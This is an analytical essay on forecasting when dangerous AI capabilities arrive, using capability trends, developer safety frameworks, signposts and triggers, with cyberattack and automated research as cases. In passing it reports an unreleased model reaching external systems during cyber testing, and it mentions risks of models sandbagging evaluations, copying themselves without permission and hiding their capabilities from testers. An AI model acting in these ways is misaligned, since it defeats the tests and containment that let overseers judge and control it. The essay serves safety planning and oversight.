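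Falling costs can make a capability dangerous even if the capability itself does not improve. Suppose an AI attack on a hospital network costs $10,000 in computing. Few criminals would spend that on a target that might not pay. If the computing cost fell 13-fold a year, it would be about $770 after one year and $59 after two. None of the five benchmarks measured hacking, and an attack has other costs, so the real fall could be much slower. Even if the computing cost fell only 5-fold a year, it would be $400 after two years.

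### From a trend to a date

To turn a trend into a date, a planner needs the present level, the doubling time and the threshold. If the horizon is *h* hours now, the threshold is *H* hours, and the doubling time is *T* days, the wait is

*T* × log₂(*H*/*h*) days.

Suppose a planner wants to know when agents will be able to do tasks that take a person a working year (about 2,000 hours). Reaching that level from 40 hours on November 20, 2026 would take 5.6 doublings. Metavert gives METR's estimate of the doubling time as 129 days, with a 95% range of 104 to 158. By ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the starting level could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

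| Starting level | Doubling time | Date of a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 129 days | November 2028 |
| 40 hours | 104 days | June 2028 |
| 40 hours | 158 days | April 2029 |
| 92 hours | 129 days | June 2028 |
| 17 hours | 129 days | April 2029 |
| 92 hours | 104 days | February 2028 |
| 17 hours | 158 days | November 2029 |
| 40 hours | 64.5 days, if progress doubles in speed | November 2027 |

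An error of about 20% in the doubling time moves the date by five months either way. If both errors are in the same direction, the possible dates run from February 2028 to November 2029. This range assumes the trend will continue, so it excludes the last row, even though the slope of Epoch's index has already doubled once since 2024.

These dates also apply only to the length of software task an AI can complete. A planner who cares about break-ins would still have to decide which time horizon makes them likely. Equal multiples of task length may also not be equally hard, as Fithian found for shorter tasks, so the doublings between a week and a year could be easier or harder than earlier ones.

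An error in the doubling time adds up with every doubling, so it is the main problem for a threshold many doublings away. An error in the starting level moves the date by about five months however near the threshold is, so it matters most when the threshold is close. If the threshold were 80 hours instead of 2,000, a planner who trusted the 40-hour figure would expect agents to reach it in four months, but if the true level were 92 hours, they would already have passed it.

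## Danger thresholds in AI safety frameworks compared with readiness gates

Forecasts of when a dangerous capability will arrive are rough, so AI developers have also tried to decide in advance how they will respond when it does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework with capability thresholds and the safeguards for each threshold.

Capability thresholds resemble readiness gates in that both tie a decision to a level of ability. But readiness gates keep buyers from trusting a technology too soon, while capability thresholds protect the public from capabilities that a developer might not notice in time.

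### How the companies define a threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. The first covers AI that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and the second covers AI that could replace the few experts who could develop new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence that they could plausibly commit sabotage and make a later catastrophe more likely, and the fourth covers automated research.

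A model would cross the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Twice as fast means two years of normal progress in one, so if better algorithms and more compute normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled pace would produce an 81-fold gain (9²). Doubling each researcher's output might fall well short of that pace.

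In 2024, Anthropic stopped naming in advance the tests that decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, partly because its best tests kept changing. It now relies on written arguments based on whatever evidence it has.

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the *High* level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and *Critical* if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development. Staff start with automated tests and add slower expert investigations where needed.

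On September 1, 2026, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the model, Astra, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. By then OpenAI was already revising its rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cyber testing, and that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

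Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centers on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Its early-warning evaluations have a lower alert threshold, which a model reaches when it might cross the critical level before the next round of tests. Google DeepMind (2025) also applies some safeguards before a model reaches the critical level. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, presumably to follow abilities that are not yet critical. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes that change but calls the new governance section thin.

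### Risks that the companies can't measure well

OpenAI has separate research categories for risks that it can't yet define or measure well, and these categories have no High or Critical level. In 2025 the risks included models deliberately doing badly on tests and models copying themselves without permission. In the 2025 edition of its framework, Google DeepMind described its approach to misaligned models as exploratory.

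Anthropic's research threshold is meant to cover fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now the company tests only AI research, which it finds easier to assess. The company has no threshold for cyberattack. It used its own discretion when it held back Claude Mythos in April because of the model's hacking ability.

In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the research threshold had become increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. This was a good way to handle an uncertain measurement, because the precaution didn't depend on resolving the uncertainty. However, the precaution was only a report, which is much less burdensome than a delay.

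### Who decides, and who can make an exception

| | Defense readiness gate | AI capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the technology work well enough to go on? | Could the model do enough harm to need stronger safeguards? |
| Assessors | Experts from outside the program, whom its manager usually recruits | The developer's staff, sometimes with outside reviewers |
| Evidence | Completed tests in a relevant environment | Tests, expert judgment and sometimes forecasts |
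| Exceptions | A senior official can issue a waiver | Company leaders can make exceptions or change the policy |
| Result of reaching the level | Money for the next stage | Extra safeguards, and possibly delay |

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. The board has to approve only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to risks other developers already create. Anthropic requires an outside review when its models have crossed the research threshold and it has removed so much from the public report that readers can't judge the risk. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four groups that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

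Anthropic can also count a threshold as crossed before anyone has demonstrated the capability, which no TRL allows. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which the company determined that it had met the research threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, the company had published its judgment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model, while the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

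Whether the threshold had been crossed was already a close call that summer. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on July 15 was low, but that they had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward "not crossed". Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so the decision depended on which answer was the default.

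Defense officials must request a waiver to get an exception, but an AI developer can rewrite its own rule. Anthropic revised its definition of the research threshold in April and again in July 2026. The July version makes clear that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that progress in that case might continue at the same pace, and the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That is a fair reason, but it leaves a gap. If a company is running short of chips or new ideas, AI could be doing most of its research and the company would still be below this part of the threshold.

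Competition can also be grounds for an exception. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep its own models' risks acceptable whatever others did, arguing that if only careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace of development. It still commits to delaying a model that crosses the research threshold if Anthropic clearly leads the field, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures.

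A law would stop companies from deciding some of these exceptions themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has meanwhile paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause is voluntary, and the company can end it when it chooses.

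### One test result, two defaults

Suppose a navy wants to buy an AI agent that tests the navy's networks by trying to break into them. A safety team wants to know whether criminals could use the same agent against hospitals. Testers give the agent 20 attempts to break into a realistic practice network, and it fails every time.

That settles the matter for the navy for now, but the safety team has learned much less. If the attempts are independent, 20 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Criminals who used an agent that good on 50 similar networks would get into about seven. The testers may also have given the agent worse tools or less computing time than a criminal would.

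Suppose that, after allowing for all this, both groups think there is a 10% chance that the agent is good enough to matter. The table gives an invented loss for each possible mistake.

| | The agent is able | The agent is not able |
|---|---|---|
| **Treat it as able** | No mistake | Navy: $100 million on a tool that doesn't work. Safety team: $10 million on safeguards nobody needed |
| **Treat it as unable** | Navy: $10 million from waiting too long. Safety team: $500 million in damage to hospitals | No mistake |

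Let *p* be the chance that the agent is able, *F* the cost of wrongly treating it as able, and *M* the cost of missing a real ability. Treating it as able is cheaper on average when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

The navy's cutoff is 100/110, or about 91%, and the safety team's is 10/510, or about 2%. At 10%, the navy should wait and the safety team should act, even though they agree about the evidence.

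The result changes if the developer makes the decision and pays for only part of the damage. If it expected to bear 1% of the $500 million, its cutoff would be 10/(10 + 5), or 67%, so even an honest developer would do nothing at 10%. This is a good argument for letting outsiders decide, or at least for making developers liable for more of the harm.

One objection to a 2% cutoff is that testers can rarely rule anything out that firmly, so nearly every new model might count as dangerous, and people would soon learn to ignore the warning. Unneeded safeguards also do harm, for example when they stop hospital staff from using a model to find flaws in the hospital's software.

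One answer is to let testers clear a model if they have positive evidence that it lacks the ability. For example, the model might repeatedly fail at an easier step that any attack would need, even with good tools and a large budget. This works less well if models can hide what they can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

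Another answer is to take temporary precautions before knowing whether a model has crossed the threshold. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the rating 25 days later. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, that work would have continued in the meantime with a model that was over the threshold. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons misuse because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them.

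### OpenAI's gates in use

The readiness default, which assumes that a technology doesn't work until it is proven, is still right for safeguards. For a developer that relies on a filter to block hacking requests, as for the navy, the more serious mistake is to trust something that doesn't work. A sound framework therefore requires proof that a safeguard works before counting on it, but treats a danger as present even when it is unproven.

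OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The eventual aim is a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI concedes that an equally rigorous one would be hard to make for AI.

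OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, divides a model's life into research, use by the company's staff and public release, with a review before each move to the next stage. During research, the main protection is containment. Before staff can use a model, it has to pass alignment tests, and the company then monitors it closely. For public release, the company adds protection against misuse. The middle stage is important because a model can do damage before any customer has seen it, for instance by sabotaging the research that staff give it, and a gate that applied only at release would come too late to prevent this.

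In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls the alignment evaluation before internal use "blocking", so a model that fails it should go no further. That would be much like a weapon failing at a readiness gate, because the model would not have shown the behavior that OpenAI requires. Stopping a model would be harder if it fell short just before a lucrative release, because the company's leaders would have to enforce their own standard even though the company stood to lose sales.

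### Notice that a threshold is approaching

When a model crosses a threshold, people learn that a capability has already arrived. Even if the developer reports this promptly, it is little help to a hospital group that needs a year to replace its old software. The developer may also find out late. In a November 2 filing that Zinner quotes, Anthropic disclosed that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration in its own development until after it had happened.

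Under Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still at least a sixfold increase in *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) away from a threshold. At the ninefold annual growth in Anthropic's later example, that safety margin would last about ten months (log 6/log 9 of a year). At double that pace, or 81-fold a year, it would last about five months, so a fixed margin gives less warning when progress is faster. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in 2024 because its methods did not let it confidently predict the margin it needed.

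Google DeepMind's alert threshold serves a similar purpose without a fixed multiple. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattack but not the critical level, and that a model released in the next few months might reach the critical level. The company sped up its work on safeguards in response.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, asks developers to define tiers of risk and, for each one, to estimate when they expect to have a model that goes beyond the highest tier their existing models have reached. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. Signatories can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The code also asks them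 to leave a safety margin in the tiers for abilities that testers failed to bring out.

These estimates are the closest thing in any of these rules to what a safety planner needs, and a regulator could compare them with what happened to learn whose to trust. But a signatory may set its tiers so far apart that a model becomes much more dangerous without entering a new one. A company can also have more than one set of definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU law, may define catastrophic risk differently from the Preparedness Framework.

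The estimates go to the EU's AI Office. Developers have to publish only a summary of their frameworks, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Zinner reports that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from passing on some material, including Anthropic's forecasts for its future models. The people who would have to replace the hospital software can't see these estimates and forecasts, so they need leading indicators they can observe themselves.

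## Designing signposts for safety planning

A hospital group that needs a year to replace its old software is assuming, even if nobody has written it down, that criminals won't have an AI agent able to take over its network before the year is up. Researchers at RAND, a nonprofit that advises the US military, developed a method for plans that rest on such assumptions. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) advises planners to list their important assumptions, work out how each could fail, and decide what to watch and what to do.

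### Signposts and triggers

Dewar and colleagues define a *signpost* as "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption". If planners assume that a dangerous capability is still far off, a signpost is an observation they choose in advance because it would change their estimate of how close the capability is.

One example of signposts comes from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a huge platform to extract gas from the Troll field off Norway. The platform made sense only if gas prices stayed high. European countries had informally agreed to limit Soviet suppliers to 35% of their market, but they might drop that limit if relations improved. Shell's planners therefore looked for Soviet politicians and economists who might lead an opening to the West. Their list included Mikhail Gorbachev and Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev took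 power and brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as an adviser.

Shell had already been trying to cut the platform's cost, and it had avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When prices collapsed, it could buy oil reserves for half their price six months earlier. The story comes from a book by Peter Schwartz, who had run Shell's scenario planning, so he may have left out the signposts that proved useless.

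Few signposts are unambiguous. For example, the US Army assumed that the United States would remain the world's main peacekeeper. Dewar and colleagues point out that even if the United Nations stepped into the next seven conflicts instead, people could still argue about whether the assumption had failed. They also prefer signposts that are hard to fake, since an opponent may send false messages.

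RAND's *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Civil Aviation Policymaking* (1997) pairs signposts with *triggers* for contingency plans. A trigger is a signpost reading at which planners have agreed in advance to take a specific action. The hospital group might track how often the cheapest available agent takes over a copy of the group's network, and agree that if the rate reaches 5%, staff will disconnect the oldest machines from the internet.

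Planners can also act before any trigger. Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* explains two kinds of early action with a plan to drive to a restaurant in an unreliable car. Repairing the car is a *shaping action*, which makes the assumption that the car will run more likely to hold. Arranging to borrow a neighbor's car is a *hedging action*, which prepares for the assumption to fail. The hospital group could press AI developers to let defenders use new models first as a shaping action, and keep backups offline as a hedging action.

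### Finding signposts on a map of advances

Shell knew that its platform depended on the price of gas, but it is harder to know which advances a dangerous AI capability depends on. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to identify these advances.

Researchers choose an event they want to anticipate and ask experts what obstacles remain, questioning each expert only about what they know from their daily work. For example, a machine learning researcher can describe the limits of current methods better than the path to human-level AI, and each limit can become a milestone. A mixed group of experts then draws a map, with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. A *canary* is a milestone with many outgoing arrows, or a bottleneck on the way to something important.

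Cremer and Whittlestone tried this for AI that matches an average adult on the abilities needed for economically relevant work. They took the milestones from earlier interviews with 25 experts and drew the arrows themselves. One of their three canaries was flexible memory, the ability to store, retrieve and revise knowledge. They expected it to help AI systems learn continuously, draw analogies and plan when rewards come late. Another was the ability to attach symbols to what a system has learned, which they thought grammar and mathematical reasoning depend on.

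The map is only an illustration, but it shows how a canary can fail. Language models became good at grammar by training on more text, without anyone first announcing that they had solved the attachment of symbols as a separate problem. Someone waiting for that announcement would have had no warning. A bottleneck is a reliable signpost only if no new method can get around it.

The map is probably more useful for narrow questions. Cremer and Whittlestone would anticipate AI that manipulates voters by asking the people who run online influence campaigns what still limits them. Planners worried about hacking could similarly ask professional security testers which parts of an attack they would not yet trust an AI agent to carry out.

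Cremer and Whittlestone would rather watch a few milestones that turn out not to matter than miss one that does. They admit that the method assumes some delay between a canary and whatever it makes possible. The arrows on their map don't show how long this delay is, so a planner would have to estimate it separately.

### Levin and Maas's six signals

Levin and Maas propose six classes of signal that concern the conditions that let a large project make progress, whichever route it takes, so the signals don't depend on naming the right advance. Levin and Maas wrote these signals for AGI and admit that they are vague, so a planner who wants to use them for hacking or automated research needs measurable versions.

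The signal that best matches the definition of an engineering problem is a *mapped set of sub-problems* that would together produce the capability if solved. An assessor can test how complete the map is by asking two experts to list the remaining sub-problems separately. If the lists have *a* and *b* items, with *m* in common, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Lists of 12 and 10 items with 8 in common suggest a total of 15, of which the experts have named 14. If only 3 are in common, the estimate rises to 40, of which they have named 19.

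The lists can come from interviews, published research agendas or a developer's internal plans. The method gives a false alarm when experts share a blind spot, because their lists agree but all omit the same thing. A company can also publish a confident roadmap to attract investors, or keep a real one secret.

The best test of whether a developer knows its *production function* is its forecasting record, meaning the share of results that fell inside the 80% ranges it registered before training. Regulators could collect these forecasts, and outsiders can make their own from public test results. The record has to be long, since a forecaster whose ranges capture only 60% of results will still get at least eight out of ten right about 17% of the time. If a developer forecasts average test scores well but hacking ability poorly, its good record on the averages would be a false alarm. A developer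 can also game the measure by setting ranges so wide that they are almost never wrong, so assessors should score the width as well.

Levin and Maas also think a runway is closer when progress depends on *capital more than talent*. A developer can buy twice as many chips, but hiring twice as many researchers may not lead to twice as many discoveries. To measure the difference, researchers can compare the gain from giving an old method more compute with the gain from using a new method with the original amount. Such experiments are expensive, so outsiders mostly have to rely on company accounts, chip sales and building permits for data centers. These can cause false alarms because developers also buy chips to serve customers. A developer can also hide a training run by renting chips through another company. The distinction between capital and talent becomes less clear once AI agents do research,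 because developers can then buy chips to do some of the work that researchers did.

*Parallel approaches* matter because some of them will fail. They give less protection against failure if they share an obstacle, as with the companies in DARPA's quantum program. For each open sub-problem, an assessor can use papers, patents and new companies to count the approaches that have made measurable progress in the past year and would fail for different reasons. The assessor should report the lowest count, since a single unsolved sub-problem can hold up everything else. Counting companies instead of approaches exaggerates progress, because rivals copy each other. A low count can also mislead, because developers may have stopped publishing the approaches that work, and because one approach is enough if it succeeds, as implosion did at Los Alamos.

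*Fast feedback* lets a developer try many ideas within a schedule. It can be measured as the usual time between proposing a change and knowing whether it helped. Evaluators inside a company could get this from its experiment logs, and outsiders can estimate it from published descriptions of training and tests. But fast feedback doesn't help if nobody knows what to try next. In the 1980s, DARPA's engineers could tell at once when their vehicle left the road, but still not know how to make its vision work. A developer that wanted to seem far from a capability could point to a slow official evaluation while its engineers relied on a quick internal one.

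The last signal is the *behavior of informed actors*, who may know things they won't publish. Levin and Maas would take notice if a laboratory suddenly sought far more money, or if a government began paying private AI companies without explaining why. They would be reassured if leading scientists admitted that they wouldn't know how to spend a much larger budget. In 2020 no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion on research and development. Levin and Maas took some comfort from the laboratories' limited budgets, which have since grown too large to offer it.

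An assessor can use accounts, job advertisements and government contracts to compare an organization's spending, hiring, security and publishing with its own past. Public forecasts are another source. Anthony (2020) asked on an online forecasting site, *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* In about October 2025, the site's combined estimate was November 2027.

If governments race because they fear their rivals, as Levin and Maas expect, their spending is evidence of fear as much as of knowledge. Companies may copy each other for the same reason. They can also exaggerate their confidence to investors, and governments can hide their budgets.

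### Safeguards from the record of readiness scoring

Because an AI developer may prefer a low readiness rating, independent assessors should run the tests themselves. They should estimate the chance that the remaining work needs a new idea, and record their estimates so that others can check how often they were right. To check integration, they can run an end-to-end test in the easiest setting where serious harm is possible.

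Each published reading should have an error range. Suppose an agent takes over the copy of the hospital network in 3 of 20 independent attempts. The best estimate of its success rate is 15%, but the 95% range runs from about 3% to 38%. A trigger at 5% falls inside that range, so the hospital group has to decide beforehand whether to compare the trigger with the best estimate or the upper end. When a missed danger would do much more harm than a false alarm, the upper end is usually the better choice.

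### How much a signpost should change an estimate

Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that a capability has become a defined engineering problem. Let *s* be the chance of seeing the signpost if it has, and *f* the chance of seeing it if it hasn't. After planners see the signpost, the probability should be

*ps*/(*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If *p* is 20%, *s* is 80% and *f* is 20%, this gives 0.16/(0.16 + 0.16), or 50%.

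If the signpost doesn't appear, the estimate should fall to about 6%, assuming nobody can hide it. If developers would conceal a real signpost half the time, *s* falls to 40%, and not seeing it lowers the estimate only from 20% to 16%.

These figures also limit which decisions the signpost can affect. If developers can't hide it, the estimate will be either 6% or 50%. A precaution worth taking at 5% is therefore worth taking now. One that requires 60% confidence needs more evidence than this signpost can supply.

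Six signposts of this quality seem to give near certainty. Each one multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, so six of them raise the original odds of 1 to 4 to 1,024 to 1, a probability of over 99.9%.

That calculation is valid only if the signposts' errors are independent. An investment boom could set off several signposts at once by paying for data centers, more approaches and quicker tests, and by encouraging optimistic roadmaps, even if an essential idea were still missing. If all six always appear together, they provide no more evidence than one, and the estimate should stay at 50%.

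The six signposts are probably partly dependent. Suppose that with probability *c* a single cause makes either all six appear or none, and that otherwise they appear independently. The chance of seeing all six is then 0.8*c* + 0.8⁶(1 − *c*) if the capability has become a defined engineering problem, and 0.2*c* + 0.2⁶(1 − *c*) if it hasn't.

| Chance of a single shared cause | Estimate after seeing all six signposts |
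|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 97% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 100% | 50% |

Even a 10% chance of a shared cause removes most of the apparent certainty. Six independent false alarms would almost never happen together, so if all six are false, a shared cause is by far the most likely explanation. Planners can reduce the problem by grouping signposts that the same event could set off and counting each group once. Two independent groups would raise the estimate from 20% to 80%.

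Nobody has measured *s* and *f* for real signposts, and 20% may be too low for *f*. In 1983 Strategic Computing had about half of Levin and Maas's signals, including a list of sub-problems, quick tests and a large commitment from a well-informed agency, but it still failed. If *f* were 50%, seeing one signpost would raise the estimate from 20% to only 29%.

### Whether the warning comes early enough

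A correct warning is useful only if

lead time > time to detect + time to decide + time to act,

where the lead time runs from the signpost's first appearance to the arrival of the capability. Dewar and colleagues use a similar test to sort actions into those that can wait and those that planners should consider taking now. If planners expect a warning, they ask whether it will leave enough time. If they expect none, they ask whether they could still act quickly enough after the assumption had failed. An action can wait only if the answer is yes.

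Suppose a signpost typically appears 12 months before agents can take over the hospital group's network, and this lead time is as uncertain as the time NASA projects take to rise from TRL 2 to TRL 5 in Coughlin's model. The lead time would then fall between about 5 and 30 months in 80% of cases. The times in the table are invented.

| Action | Months to detect | Months to decide | Months to act | Chance of enough time |
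|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the old software | 2 | 3 | 12 | 32% |
| Set up offline backups and practice restoring them | 2 | 1 | 3 | 83% |
| Disconnect the oldest machines, as agreed beforehand | 2 | 0 | 1 | 97% |

The group should start replacing its software now, since waiting for the signpost would probably leave too little time. Approving the money in advance would turn the signpost into a trigger and remove the three months of deciding, but the chance of having enough time would rise only to 42%. Disconnecting machines takes little time and would disrupt the hospitals' work, so it makes sense to wait for the trigger before doing that.

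Early signposts tend to be less reliable. A new data center or a better roadmap may appear years before a dangerous capability, but often no such capability follows. A successful attack on a practice network is much stronger evidence, but it may leave only weeks to respond. Early signs are therefore best used to start slow preparations that would be useful even if the capability never arrived, while demonstrations are better triggers for quick, disruptive measures.

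### The argument that there will be no fire alarm

In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that people are in much the same position with AGI. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expects no sign to have that effect before AGI arrives.

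People can always explain an achievement away. A computer's win over the world chess champion in 1997, for example, showed partly that AI had improved and partly that chess needed less general intelligence than people had thought. Even the people closest to a breakthrough misjudge it, and people further from the work usually know even less. In 1901, Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was 50 years off, and he and his brother flew two years later. According to Yudkowsky, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one.

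Grace (2021) replies that real fire alarms don't work this way either. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. Grace thinks concern about most dangers grows gradually, as evidence builds and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, and that fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it.

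Planners also don't need everyone to agree that a capability is near. When Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and explained that he meant 10%, the physicist Isidor Rabi objected that 10% was not remote if people might die of it. Two people who disagree about the odds can still agree that either estimate justifies a modest precaution.

Triggers help because people can agree on them before they know who will be embarrassed if one is met. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader suggested that people leave when an alarm rings because they have practiced since childhood, and that they could train themselves to respond to a chosen AI advance in the same way. A hospital group can adopt such a trigger without convincing anyone else. This is harder for an AI company whose leaders can rewrite the trigger when following it becomes expensive.

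Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said no system would reach 80% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was between 50% and 60%, and within months a system reached about 70%. Someone could ask experts this question every year and publish their answers. If AI did one of the listed things early, the experts who had listed it would find the result hard to dismiss.

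Yudkowsky is probably right that universal agreement won't come in time. The US government acted quickly on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but the capability that worried it already existed by then. The essay mainly criticizes people who put off all preparation until a clear sign appears, though. The lead-time calculation supports that criticism, since an organization that waits for proof will have time only for its quickest measures.

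### The worry that signposts could start a race

If a public signpost shows that a massively funded project could now succeed, governments may see it as a reason to start one. Levin and Maas take this risk seriously but think it is better for everyone to study the question openly than for governments to guess in private. They add that shared measures could help democracies judge whether an authoritarian rival had secretly started such a project.

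Public assessments of whether a dangerous capability is within reach help most while it is still out of reach. Suppose five governments each make a private assessment, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a crash project would succeed. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one starts a project is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If they all trust one public assessment with the same error rate, the chance is 10%, but when that assessment is wrong, all five may start at once. When the capability really is within reach, every government learns this from a public assessment, including any that would have missed it.

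Cremer and Whittlestone warn that a good map of milestones could also improve the field's research plans and speed up the progress it was meant to monitor. They still think the benefits of public debate are likely to be greater.

Preparations can also send a signal to rivals. Dewar and colleagues compare a badly handled hedge to backing away from a wild animal, which may provoke an attack. Similarly, a government that quietly bought up chips in case its rivals raced might provoke them to race, whereas helping hospitals fix their software would threaten nobody.

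Some signposts are more dangerous to publish than others. A rival could use a detailed list of remaining sub-problems to decide what to work on, so assessors have good reason to show it only to regulators and a few independent reviewers. A success rate on a practice network reveals much less about how to build the agent, and it is the figure the hospital group needs. Assessors could publish that rate with its error range and say whether it has reached a trigger, while keeping the list confidential. The public would then have to trust the reviewers about the list, which is another reason to choose reviewers whom the developer does not pay.

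## Reading the signposts for cyberattack and automated AI research

As of December 2026, the six signals that Levin and Maas proposed are mostly present for cyberattack and mixed for automated AI research. Breaking into ordinary organizations' networks already looks like a defined engineering problem. Fully replacing AI researchers probably isn't one yet, but AI may have roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic.

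### Cyberattack

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder practice networks with advice from the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI's post of December 1, 2026 reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the summer, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the model took just over five hours without human help and that the speed of progress surprised AISI.

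If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 imply a true success rate of at least about 78%, with 95% confidence. That rate applies only to this network, and AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI's customers would face those safeguards, but someone who stole the model might be able to remove them.

Real attacks are less advanced. On November 3, officials said that software makers were fixing far more security flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, so the agency took more than two months to report the change.

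The attackers combined automated hacking tools with cheap downloadable models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. These tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. But Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC saw no new kinds of weakness and said good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks. The tools are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though future versions may be stealthier.

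A single readiness score would hide the difference between these two kinds of evidence. Criminals already use AI to help attack poorly secured organizations, so that capability is at TRL 9. An agent that takes over a well-secured network without human help is at TRL 5 or 6 on the public evidence, depending on how closely Zero Energy resembles a real network.

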